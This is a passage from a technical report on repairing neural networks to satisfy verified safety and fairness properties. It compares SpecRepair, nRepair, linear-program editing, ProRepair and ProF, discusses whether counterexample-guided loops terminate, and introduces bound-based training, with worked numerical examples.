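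Write J(θ) for the original loss with weights θ, fᵢ(θ) for the value of f at the i-th counterexample, and μᵢ for that counterexample's penalty weight. With v counterexamples, the penalised loss is

J(θ) + μ₁·max(0, −f₁(θ)) + … + μᵥ·max(0, −fᵥ(θ)).

A small invented example shows why the doubling is necessary. At a counterexample to Property 2, a network gives "clear of conflict" a score of 0.8 and no other advisory more than 0.6, so f = −0.2. Suppose training can change only one number, b, which the network adds to the "clear of conflict" score on every input. Then f = −0.2 − b at the counterexample. Suppose also that the original loss is 5b², so any change to b makes the network slightly worse at its ordinary job. With a penalty weight of 1, the penalised loss is

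5b² + max(0, 0.2 + b).

At b = 0, the original loss has a slope of 0 and the penalty has a slope of 1. Training moves b against the total slope, so a step size of 0.05 takes it to −0.05. The slope there is 10 × (−0.05) + 1 = 0.5, and the next step takes b to −0.075. The steps converge on −0.1, where the two slopes cancel. This halves the violation, but f is still −0.1. SpecRepair then doubles the penalty weight to 2, which moves the minimum to b = −0.2. There, the "clear of conflict" score ties with the highest other score, which Property 2 allows. The repair raises the original loss from 0 to 0.2.

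A penalty weight of 4 would not change b, because the penalty disappears once f reaches zero. Like the minimal label corrections of Zavatteri and colleagues, the penalty therefore moves the counterexample only to the edge of what the property allows. Nearby inputs may still violate the property, so a new search is needed.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that repairs succeeded more often when the optimiser continued to the lowest value, the most-violating counterexample, than when it stopped at the first negative value, although stopping early could save time. This is plausibly because a correction large enough for the worst input also corrects milder violations around it.

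### Other repair methods from the same period

DL2, a tool from 2019, also converts logical properties into a term of the loss, but it has no verifier at the end. Training stops after many iterations whether or not the property holds, so the user has to check the result separately.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, leave the original network in place and build modified copies for the situations in which it fails. Their tool, nRepair, starts by trying to verify the property on its whole input set. If the proof fails, it cuts the set in half and tries again on each half, until it has isolated the pieces where the proof still fails. The ACAS Xu networks had between 2 and 22 such pieces each. For each piece, nRepair makes a copy of the network and repairs it:

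- It finds a counterexample in the piece and calculates how strongly the output of each unit affects the violation.
- It fixes the output of the most influential unit at a constant value that reduces the violation.
- It repeats this until the verifier proves the property for the copy on that piece.

On average, three of a network's 300 units needed to change. In use, a gate checks every input and sends those in a failing piece to the matching copy and all others to the original network.

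Dong and colleagues repaired every failing piece in 32 of 36 ACAS Xu tasks. They suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls into one of the few unrepaired pieces. The gate leaves the network's behaviour unchanged outside the failing pieces, but the scores can jump where it switches from one network to another. The copies are also unsuitable for general use. Copies of their largest image classifiers (seven layers of 100 units) kept only 60% to 66% of the original accuracy when applied to all inputs.

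Goldberger and colleagues' 2020 method, minimal modification, uses the verifier Marabou to find the smallest change to the weights that corrects the network's behaviour. Dong and colleagues object that the method changes only the output layer, which they think is often too late in the network to correct a fault. They also object that it corrects one concrete input at a time, although a property may have a great many counterexamples.

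Repair by exact reachability analysis starts from all the violations at once, because the analysis computes every output that a network can produce from a given input set. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 that outputs 2·ReLU(x) − 0.5, and a property that forbids outputs above 1. The output is −0.5 for negative x and rises steadily to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 1, so every input above 0.75 violates the property. The analysis returns this whole interval, whereas a search for the most-violating counterexample would return only x = 1. Training can then push all the forbidden outputs back towards the limit, and repeating the analysis can prove that the property holds. The analysis has to treat each linear piece of the network separately, which makes it difficult to apply to networks with many pieces. None of the comparisons below includes a tool of this kind.

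### The 2022 comparison

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested four of these tools on 36 repair tasks from ACAS Xu, with a limit of three hours per task. A repair counted as successful only if ERAN proved the property for the final network. Newer tools have since appeared, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Tool | Repaired | Still faulty | "Unknown" | Out of time | Median agreement with the original | Median time |
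|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | – | 10,832 s |

(The paper lists only 35 runs for minimal modification.)

SpecRepair and nRepair were about equally successful, but SpecRepair changed far fewer decisions. It also kept the scores close to the old ones. The median of the average change was 0.1, compared with 6 for DL2 and almost 2,000 for nRepair. Large score changes matter if another component uses the scores as well as the final advisory. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues attribute DL2's failures to its built-in loss function and its lack of a stopping rule that depends on the property.

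Of the 36 tasks in the comparison, 33 concerned Property 2. The other three concerned Property 7 on one network, and both Property 8 and a combination of five properties, as separate tasks, on another. No tool repaired any of these three. The comparison is therefore good evidence about Property 2, but it gives little reason to expect success on a full specification.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues measured agreement by counting how often the repaired network chose the same advisory as the original. They sampled inputs uniformly at random because the ACAS Xu training data is unpublished. Uniform sampling treats every encounter as equally likely, so the 99.5% is not an estimate of how often the advice would stay the same in real flights. Each tool's median includes only its own successful repairs, so the medians cover different networks.

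nRepair's 87.6% agreement with the original network is puzzling. Its gate sends every input outside the failing pieces to the original network, so the repaired and original networks should agree perfectly on most of the input space. The samples may have come from within the property's input set, or the comparison may have run a modified copy without the gate. Dong and colleagues report 97.5% agreement, but they sampled from the property's input set and discarded every point where the original network broke the property. They also report an average repair time of about six minutes, nearly all spent on verification, whereas the later test found a median of 10 seconds. nRepair's side effects and speed therefore remain uncertain.

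The ranking changed when Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested image classifiers. Each task was to make a network locally robust around one image, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.03. The MNIST network, which classifies handwritten digits, has five hidden layers of 100 units and had already undergone bound-based training. The CIFAR-10 network, which classifies small colour photographs, has four convolutional layers.

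| Network and original accuracy | Tool | Repaired (of 100) | Median accuracy afterwards | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 97.8% | SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% | 164 s |
| | nRepair | 84 | 97.3% | 36 s |
| | DL2 | 10 | 91.9% | 18,839 s |
| CIFAR-10, 58.6% | SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% | 4,270 s |
| | DL2 | 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 s |

DL2 was far behind on MNIST but repaired every CIFAR-10 case, while SpecRepair failed on 12. nRepair did not support convolutional layers. DL2 and SpecRepair both increased accuracy on CIFAR-10. The original network was evidently far from fully trained, and the extra training helped it in general, so the CIFAR-10 figures don't measure how much the repairs themselves reduced accuracy.

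Repairing one image at a time is of limited use because a deployed classifier has to handle many. On MNIST, SpecRepair repaired all ten groups of 10 images and three of four groups of 25, though the median accuracy fell to about 93%. nRepair failed on every group.

### Editing weights with a linear program

Minimal modification ran out of time partly because it used a general verifier to choose the weights. Several later methods choose them with a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities and can be solved with fast, mature software. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement*, explain how three of these methods, PRDNN (2021), REASSURE (2022) and APRNN (2023), make repair linear. As long as no ReLU unit switches between on and off, the network's output is a linear function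 of the weights in any one layer. Each requirement on the output then becomes a linear inequality in the changes to those weights.

Suppose a network answers "yes" when the score s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ is at least zero, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of its last two hidden units. The weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. On one input, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2, so the score is −1, but the property requires "yes". Write d₁ and d₂ for the changes to the weights. The smallest repair solves

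minimise |d₁| + |d₂| subject to (1 + d₁)·1 + (−1 + d₂)·2 ≥ 0.

The constraint simplifies to d₁ + 2d₂ ≥ 1. The smallest total change that satisfies it leaves w₁ as it is and raises w₂ by 0.5, which brings the score to exactly zero.

The same calculation can cover a whole region of inputs. Let the input x vary between 0 and 1, with h₁ = 1 + x and h₂ = 2 − x. Both units stay on, so the score is linear in x and is lowest at one end of the interval. Two constraints, one for each end, therefore cover every input in between. With the new weights, the score is 0 at x = 0 and 1.5 at x = 1, so the property holds on the entire interval.

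The edit also affects inputs elsewhere. For one with h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 1, the correct answer is "no", but the edit raises its score from −0.4 to 0.1, so the network now answers "yes". The linear program contained no constraint for this input, so it could not prevent the error.

In practice, the main obstacle is the number of constraints. A rectangular region has 4 corners with two inputs and 65,536 with 16. A region also usually contains many linear pieces, each with its own corners, and the method has to find them all before it can write the constraints. In two dimensions, the pieces are polygons that a program can list, but with more inputs the list quickly becomes too long. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that PRDNN could handle only two-dimensional regions in networks of ACAS Xu's size, so it could not be used for Property 2, which covers a five-dimensional region.

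APRNN avoids listing the pieces by forcing every unit to have the same on-off state at all corners of the region, which makes the whole region a single linear piece. This extended the method to 16 dimensions, but Ma and colleagues report that one such repair led to a linear program with over a billion coefficients, which took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory. Fixing the units' states this way can also leave the linear program without a solution.

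### Moving features into the right place

Ma, Wang and colleagues developed a tool called ProRepair in response to these problems. They divide a network into early layers, which turn the input into a list of numbers called features, and late layers, which turn the features into an answer. The preimage of an answer is the set of all features that the late layers turn into that answer. PRDNN and APRNN edit the late layers, which shifts the preimages for every input, including those the network had handled correctly. ProRepair instead adjusts only the early layers, until the features of the counterexample lie in the preimage of the correct answer.

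Calculating a full preimage is impractical, so ProRepair looks for a small box inside it:

1. It computes linear bounds on the output over the property's region and selects the input where they indicate the worst violation. It then runs the network to check that this input really is a counterexample.
2. It places a small box around the features of the counterexample and bounds the output over that box. If the bounds don't prove that the whole box leads to a permitted answer, it moves the box in the direction that improves them and tries again.
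3. It adjusts the early layers by gradient descent, the usual method of training, so that the features move towards the centre of the box.
4. It tries to prove the property on the region. If that fails, it cuts the region in half and returns to the first step, with a limit of 10,000 subregions. It cuts along the input with the largest product of width and influence on the output.

ProRepair is therefore closer to SpecRepair than to a linear program. Like SpecRepair, it alternates between finding counterexamples, training on them and attempting a proof, but its loss is defined on features and it uses no training data.

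On ACAS Xu, ProRepair produced a proof of Property 2 for all 36 networks tested, in an average of 4.4 seconds. APRNN did so for 8, even though the researchers had first divided the region by hand into more than 500 parts. Ma and colleagues describe APRNN as the best existing method, but their comparison does not include SpecRepair or nRepair, which had repaired 28 and 29 of 33 networks for the same property. Two of the 36 networks are not among the 34 that Dong and colleagues found to violate Property 2, so they may have satisfied it from the start. Most importantly, the ACAS Xu results give the number of subregions and the running time but not how closely the repaired networks agree with the originals, so they don't show whether ProRepair preserves the advice as well as SpecRepair did.

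The tests on images do measure side effects. In one of them, each tool received 100 distorted digits, all with the same type of distortion, and had to make a network with six layers of 100 units classify them correctly. The averages over 15 types of distortion were:

| Tool | Accuracy on normal digits | Accuracy on other distorted digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
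| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 1,921 s |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5.1 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 100 s |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 s |

All four tools corrected the 100 digits. REASSURE adds a separate patch for each faulty input, which Ma and colleagues compare to a look-up table. The patches don't make the network worse, but they barely improve its results on similar inputs. ProRepair lowered the network's accuracy on normal digits by 0.7 percentage points and raised it by almost 13 points on distorted digits that it had not used for the repair.

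APRNN and ProRepair differed more on larger networks. The researchers planted backdoors, hidden patterns that trigger a wrong answer, in image classifiers and gave each tool 50 affected images to correct. On a traffic-sign classifier with the VGG11 design, APRNN corrected all 50, but accuracy on normal images fell from about 97.5% to between 5% and 20%, depending on the type of backdoor. ProRepair also corrected all 50 and kept accuracy at 96% or higher. It did similarly well on ResNet18, an 18-layer network. However, the guarantee in these experiments covers only the 50 images, and running the repaired network on them would confirm the same result, so the proof adds little.

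Guarantees for whole regions are more valuable, but the tests of them were more limited. With up to nine variable pixels, both tools preserved accuracy on an MNIST network with three layers of 100 units. At 16 variable pixels, APRNN's worst repair lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. When all 784 pixels could vary by only 0.001 each, ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. If both papers use the same pixel scale, SpecRepair's MNIST repairs covered changes 30 times as large, but earlier training had made its network easier to verify.

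### Repairing unfair decisions

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) combines training with a solver. Its tool, ProF, repairs networks that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether an applicant is creditworthy. The property is individual fairness, which requires that people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, race or age, receive the same decision. For each person, the input set contains everyone similar to them, and the network must give the same decision for the whole set.

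ProF starts by training the early layers. For each of 100 people, it computes lower and upper bounds on every feature across all similar people. It then uses gradient descent to narrow the gap between these bounds, so that similar people get similar features. The ordinary loss on a further 100 to 500 training examples keeps the network accurate. This training makes unfair decisions less likely but does not rule them out.

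In the second stage, a solver calculates the smallest change to the last layer that makes the decision provably uniform around each of the 100 people. Choosing between "all yes" and "all no" requires one binary variable per person, which turns the linear program into a mixed-integer program that is harder to solve. A larger network does not increase the number of these variables.

The bounds that the solver works with determine how much it has to change. In an example from the paper, a network computes

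h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), score = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂.

The protected attribute x₁ lies between 0 and 8, and x₂ between −1 and 1. A person at (4, 0) has a score of 0.2 and receives a "yes", while a similar person at (8, 1) has a score of −0.6 and receives a "no". Plain interval bounds place both h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 14, although the two cannot both be 14. With these bounds, a repair that treats both weights alike has to shrink them from 0.1 to about 0.036 to keep the score from falling below zero. ProF's linear bounds, which keep track of x₁ and x₂, limit the sum of h₁ and h₂ to 19.6 instead of 28, so reducing the weights to 0.051 is enough. The true maximum of the sum is 16, which would allow weights of 0.0625. Looser bounds make the solver alter the network more, to guard against cases that cannot occur.

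Ma and colleagues tested ProF on networks for four data sets: income, credit, bank marketing and the risk that a defendant reoffends. Averaged over nine combinations of a data set and a protected attribute, the results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment possible, 100 people used for the repair | 9.2% | 0% |
| Unfair treatment possible, full data sets | 10.6% | 0.4% |
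| Unfair treatment possible, random points in the input space | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The repairs took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. The largest loss was 3.6 points, for age in the reoffending data. Simple retraining on examples with an altered protected attribute reduced accuracy slightly less, by 1.8 points, but left unfair treatment possible for 4.1% of the people in the full data sets.

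The guarantee holds only around the 100 people in the first row. The other rows are measurements, and searching specifically for unfair decisions turns up more violations than those rows show. Ma and colleagues ran four tools that do this. On average, the tools found 5% to 16% as many cases after the repair as before. The worst result was for race in the income data, where one tool still found 74% as many. An organisation that needed to guarantee fairness for every possible applicant would have to prove it separately.

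### Choosing between retraining and editing

A solver provides the proof together with the new weights, and it can also report that the constraints have no solution. The engineer then knows that no change to the chosen layer will satisfy them and can try a different layer or looser requirements. When SpecRepair runs out of time, the engineer does not know whether more training would have helped. However, SpecRepair's successes cover the entire input set of a property such as Property 2, while most of the solver-based results cover selected images or people.

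Side effects are a stronger argument for retraining. A solver minimises the change to the weights, but even a small change can greatly alter the network's behaviour, which is what users care about. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues make this point about minimal modification and PRDNN, which do not consider the original training data. The traffic-sign results for APRNN support it. Retraining on the original data helps preserve the network's other answers. ProRepair shows that a repair can preserve them without training data, at least on images, if it leaves the late layers unchanged.

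The choice of method often depends on what data is available. SpecRepair needs the original training set or, failing that, a large sample of the original network's outputs. ProF needs a few hundred examples. The linear-programming methods and ProRepair need only the network and the property, so they suit an engineer who has bought a model and cannot obtain its training data.

Verification limits all of these methods. SpecRepair's search and training can run on large networks, but its repair is not guaranteed until the verifier finishes. Linear programs are limited instead by the number of corners of the input region. ProRepair replaces the corners with bounds, which lets it handle many more inputs, but the bounds become looser as the region grows. When Ma and colleagues allowed 160 of a CIFAR-10 classifier's input values to vary, 9 of 50 repairs failed. They explain that in such cases ProRepair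 may keep cutting the region into smaller parts without reaching a proof.

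## Whether the loop ends

Every successful run of the counterexample-guided loop ends in a proof, but nobody seems to have shown that every run on an ordinary neural network succeeds or even stops. Boetius and colleagues treated repair as robust optimisation, which looks for the best choice that satisfies a condition at every point of a given set. They proved that the loop ends for some simple models and that it can run forever in some other cases. They left the question open for ordinary neural networks, the case that matters most in practice.

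### Infinitely many constraints

Each round of the loop minimises the loss J under only the constraints at the counterexamples found so far, out of the repair problem's infinitely many. This is why the result is optimal if the loop stops. Suppose there are ten counterexamples, and the best weights for those ten have a loss of 0.30. Any weights that satisfy the whole property also satisfy the ten constraints, so their loss is at least 0.30. If the verifier then proves the whole property for the ten-point solution, no better repair exists. The argument assumes that each round finds the true minimum of J. Training usually finds a local minimum at best, meaning weights that no small change would improve, and the repair is then only locally optimal.

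Mathematicians know the same loop as the Blankenship–Falk algorithm. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) restates the classical result that, if the initial constraints confine the solution to a closed and bounded region, the algorithm either stops at an optimum or produces solutions that accumulate only at optima. However, *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) points out that the algorithm may need infinitely many rounds to satisfy every constraint. One can stop once the remaining violation is smaller than some tolerance, but a network with even a tiny violation is not verified.

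A model with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Its output is 1 − 2wx + x² for an input x between 0 and 2, and the property requires the output to be at least zero. The loss is the distance of w from 2. For w between 0 and 2, the output is lowest at x = w, where it equals 1 − w², so the repair with the lowest loss is w = 1. The loop starts at w = 2, and the most-violating counterexample, x = 2, forces w down to 1.25. The next one, x = 1.25, forces it to 1.025, and the one after that to 1.0003. In exact arithmetic, w approaches 1 but never reaches it.

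### Where the answer is known

Boetius and colleagues' results assume a verifier that always returns the counterexample with the largest violation. The two positive results also require the satisfaction function f to be linear in the model's output.

| Model | Input set | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Bounded region with flat sides | Always |
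| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Always |
| Neural network | Bounded | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Not always |

For a linear model, f changes at a constant rate in any direction, so its lowest value over a box is at a corner. A box with five inputs has 32 corners. If the verifier returns a corner already on the list, f is at least zero there, because the last round of training enforced it. Since this is the lowest value of f over the box, the property is proved. The loop therefore ends after at most 33 verifications.

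A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron is not linear, but as one input increases and the others stay fixed, its output either never falls or never rises. Any worst-case point can therefore be moved to a corner, by shifting each input in turn to one of its limits, without raising f. That corner is just as bad, so the same counting argument applies, provided the verifier returns a corner when several points tie.

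With an unbounded input set, the counterexamples can grow without limit. Boetius and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one adjustable weight w and two outputs, max(0, −w) and max(0, w − x). The property requires the outputs to add up to at least 1 for every real number x. The training loss is the first output, which is lowest when w is zero or more. At w = 0, the input x = 0 gives a sum of 0, and correcting it moves w to 1. Then x = 1 gives a sum of 0, which moves w to 2, and so on for ever. The loop moves further and further from w = −1, which satisfies the property for every x.

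Practical properties have bounded input sets. Even Property 2 of ACAS Xu, whose formula sets no upper limit on distance, applies only within each network's bounded input range. Neither argument works for a network with a bounded input set. The network's worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move whenever the weights change, so the corners are not enough. The counterexamples also cannot grow without limit, because they must stay within the set.

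Whether the loop ends still appears to be an open question. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) write, citing Boetius and colleagues, that fine-tuning gives up any guarantee of termination or progress. They prove that their own method, ReachECO, ends by restricting it to controllers that divide the possible situations into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. A repair changes the actions in some cells. The method may end with "unknown" instead of a safe controller.

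*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) avoids the loop. It replaces the infinitely many constraints with a finite grid of points and a safety margin at each, so solving a single linear program gives the repair.

### Why the choice of counterexample matters

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues show that this can make the loop run forever, even for a linear model. Their model outputs t − x for x between 0 and 1, where t is its only weight, and the property requires the output to be at least zero. The loss is the absolute value of t, so training keeps t as close to zero as the counterexamples found so far allow. The property holds at x = 1 only if t is at least 1.

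Suppose the verifier returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, following the formula 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Each correction raises t just enough to satisfy the latest constraint:

| Round | Counterexample x | t after the correction | Lowest remaining output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.167 | −0.833 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 8 | 2/5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 98 | 49/100 | 0.49 | −0.51 |

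Every x the verifier returns is a genuine counterexample, since it is larger than the current t. But t only approaches 1/2, so the model always fails on at least half of the input set. If the verifier instead returned the worst violation at the start, x = 1, a single correction would raise t to 1, and the next verification would prove the property.

The example also shows that the loop can run forever even when each correction makes the model right on more inputs than before.

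### Verifiers that stop early in practice

To test whether this problem occurs in practice, Boetius and colleagues ran SpecRepair's training method with two versions of the verifier ERAN, one that stopped at the first counterexample and one that searched for the most-violating one. Each MNIST task required local robustness around 25 images of digits. The ACAS Xu tasks covered the 34 networks that violate Property 2. In the other two sets, very small networks predict whether two particles will collide or help look up a number in a database. A run counted as faster only if it saved more than 30 seconds. The percentages for speed and rounds come from Boetius and colleagues' conference talk.

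| | MNIST | ACAS Xu | Collisions | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 34 | 100 | 50 |
| Repaired, first counterexample | 100% | 100% | 90% | 92% |
| Repaired, most-violating | 96% | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| First counterexample faster | 86% | 97% | 10% | 0% |
| Most-violating faster | 6% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| First counterexample needed fewer rounds | 20% | 18% | 28% | 0% |
| Most-violating needed fewer rounds | 56% | 79% | 56% | 0% |

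Using the most-violating counterexamples usually reduced the number of rounds, but on the larger networks finding them took more time than it saved. All the additional failures on MNIST and ACAS Xu were runs that reached the three-hour limit. The other runs failed because training could not remove the counterexamples it had. No run took an unusually high number of rounds, which would have suggested an endless loop.

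A falsifier can offer a compromise. On MNIST, the falsifier BIM was about ten times as fast as the verifier and could find worse violations. Starting with BIM gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases. But on ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples.

Boetius and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why the loop ends in practice with verifiers that stop early. One likely reason is that the sequence in the t − x example is contrived. A single counterexample close to 1 would nearly finish the repair, and nothing makes a real verifier avoid that region forever. Another is that training in the experiments had to raise f to at least 0.0001 at each counterexample, not just to zero.

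A margin can rule out an endless loop. Suppose training must raise f to at least ε at every listed counterexample. Suppose also that it keeps the weights within fixed limits, so that f changes by at most some number L per unit of distance between inputs. At a new counterexample f is below zero, so it must lie more than ε/L away from every earlier one. A bounded input set has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must stop, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

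In the t − x example, a margin of 0.01 brings t to 0.41 after eight corrections. The next number in the sequence, about 0.409, is then no longer a counterexample, so the verifier in Boetius and colleagues' example returns x = 1, and the loop ends with t = 1.01. The same margin ends the loop in the earlier example with w after three corrections. The margin changes the model slightly more than necessary.

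This argument does not settle the open question, which is about repair without a margin and without limits on the weights. It also assumes that training succeeds in every round, and its bound on the number of rounds can be enormous when the network has many inputs.

In *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, Mutapcic and Boyd (2008) proved that the alternation converges for convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one, if each round finds the exact worst case. They reported that approximate worst cases also seemed to work very well.

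### How repairs fail in practice

*Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) warns that repeated retraining can cycle between safety properties, restoring one while losing another. Suppose a model outputs a single number t, and one property requires t to be at least 0.4 while another requires it to be at most 0.6. The corrected label is 1 for a violation of the first property and 0 for a violation of the second. An engineer who trains only on the newest counterexample moves t to 1, then to 0, then back to 1. Training on both counterexamples with squared error gives 0.5, which satisfies both properties.

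It therefore helps to keep every old counterexample and train on all properties together, but this doesn't protect inputs outside the saved counterexamples. Santa Cruz and colleagues go further and repair one unsafe state at a time under constraints that keep a whole set of states safe. Their special architecture gives each linear piece of the controller its own weights, so an edit can target the faulty piece. Each repaired controller is safe at more states than the one before, but the t − x example shows that this alone doesn't make the process end.

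**The network memorises counterexamples.** A flexible network can learn the correct output at one point and still fail at points nearby. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a loop that samples extra training points around each counterexample to prevent this. Another remedy is to train on descriptions of whole unsafe regions. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), this produced a proof for a pendulum task after 1,563 iterations on average, compared with 1,934 for random sampling. The number of iterations also varied less between runs, with a spread of 111 compared with 506.

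Small violations may remain even after a long loop. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) then shrinks the region it claims to prove until that region contains no known counterexamples. This is legitimate if the smaller region still covers the situations in which the controller will operate.

If the properties conflict, no weights can satisfy them all and the loop cannot succeed. For linear models, Boetius and colleagues can detect this exactly. Only the corners of the input region matter, so they replace the infinitely many constraints with a finite number and use a solver to find the best weights or show that none exist. They tried this on 100 linear models that predict the position of a number in a sorted list. With a permitted error of 100 positions, the solver found valid weights for 72% of the models, so the other 28% could not be repaired.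 SpecRepair succeeded on 58%, so about a third of its failures were avoidable, although the researchers had limited it to two rounds.

No comparably simple test exists for networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) analyses whether changing at most k weights can repair a network. Even checking a proposed repair means solving a verification problem, which is already hard, and the paper conjectures that the repair problem belongs to a class generally thought to be harder still. Failed training therefore doesn't prove that the properties conflict.

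Some conflicts disappear when the repair starts earlier, because a car that is already too close to an obstacle and moving too fast has no safe action left. ReachECO first looks for a safe alternative at the step where the failure occurs. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches again, now requiring safety for one more step. Two repairs may still call for different actions in the same cell, so Kresse and colleagues require a new controller to satisfy all the collected constraints at once.

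**When the verifier answers "unknown"**, the model may already satisfy the property. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) explains how this happens with a verifier that checks a grid of points. In this report's notation, the verifier accepts a model only if f is at least L·τ at every grid point, where τ is the greatest distance from any input to the nearest grid point. Otherwise, it returns the points where f is smaller than L·τ, though f may still be positive at all of them.

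For a square input set with both coordinates running from −1 to 1 and L = 10, a grid of 143 by 143 points, about 20,000 in total, is enough for a proof if the lowest value of f is 0.1. If the lowest value is 0.01, the same calculation gives about two million points. If it is exactly zero, no finite grid is guaranteed to be enough. Retraining at this stage can spoil a valid model, so it is better to run the verifier for longer on the same weights first. Preciado proved more models valid this way.

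### Stopping rules

An engineer can watch for each of these problems while the loop runs. The following rules are practical safeguards, not theorems:

| Problem | Warning sign | What to try | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | A property that held before fails again | Train on all old counterexamples and all properties together | The same set of properties fails again after this change |
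| Memorising | New counterexamples lie close to old ones | Add neighbouring points or a margin, or train on bounds over whole regions | The lowest value of f has not risen for a preset number of rounds |
| Conflict | Training cannot satisfy all the listed counterexamples | Train on the list alone, without the ordinary loss, and then try a larger network | Training still fails, and someone has to review the properties |
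| "Unknown" | The verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample | Allow more time, then retrain with a larger margin | The time is used up, and the model counts as unverified unless a smaller region is acceptable |

If training on the list of counterexamples alone succeeds, the properties can all be satisfied together at those points, and the difficulty is probably a conflict between the properties and the model's ordinary task. The engineer can then decide how much accuracy on that task to give up.

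Every run also needs an overall limit. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) counts a run as a failure if it reaches a preset maximum time without a proof. A limit on lost accuracy is just as important, because a loop can end with a proven model that is too inaccurate to be useful. Such a limit could have stopped Zavatteri and colleagues' 136-round repair of a household-robot network earlier.

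## Training on bounds over whole regions

A penalty on a counterexample acts at a single input, so the violation may reappear at a nearby one. Bound-based training, also called certified training, instead penalises the worst case over a whole region of inputs. Computing the exact worst case would mean solving the verification problem at every training step, so the loss uses a verifier's lower bound on the satisfaction function f over the region. Training raises this bound. Once it reaches zero, the same calculation proves that the property holds throughout the region, without anyone having to find a counterexample.

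### Interval bounds on a tiny network

The simplest bounds are the lower and upper limits of interval bound propagation. A positive weight multiplies both limits, and a negative weight also swaps them. A ReLU unit acts on each limit separately. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(2x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = h₁ − w·h₂, with w = 4.

The property requires y to be at least zero for every x in this range, so f = y. The limits are:

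| Value | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 1 | 1 | 3 |
| h₁ | 1 | 3 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| y | 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1 | 3 − 4 × 0 = 3 |

The network has the property, since its output rises from 1 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 1 at x = 1, but a lower limit of −1 doesn't prove it. A counterexample-guided loop would find nothing to correct, while bound-based training still changes the network. The lower limit of y is 1 − 0.5w, so the penalty is 0.5w − 1 while this is positive. With a step size of 1, each training step lowers w by 0.5. Four steps take w from 4 to 2, which raises the lower limit to 0, and a single pass of interval arithmetic then proves the property.

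The output at x = 1 has meanwhile risen from 1 to 2. If 1 was the correct answer there, making the property provable has reduced accuracy. The same happens in large networks, where training moves the weights to values for which simple bounds are tight enough. This makes the trained network easier to verify, but it also rules out networks that have the property but whose bounds are too loose to prove it, and some of those would have fitted the data better.

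The lower limit was loose because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although h₁ is 1 only at x = 0 and h₂ is 0.5 only at x = 1. In an extreme case, two units both compute ReLU(x) and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, each unit lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives the difference bounds of −1 and 1. Cutting the interval into ten equal pieces narrows the bounds to −0.1 and 0.1, but no finite number of cuts brings them to 0.

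The linear bounds that Li and colleagues describe avoid much of this looseness by expressing each limit in terms of x. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is x − x = 0. When x can range from −1 to 1, linear bounds are no longer exact. ReLU(x) then lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, which puts the difference between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval bounds still put it between −1 and 1.

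### The cost in accuracy

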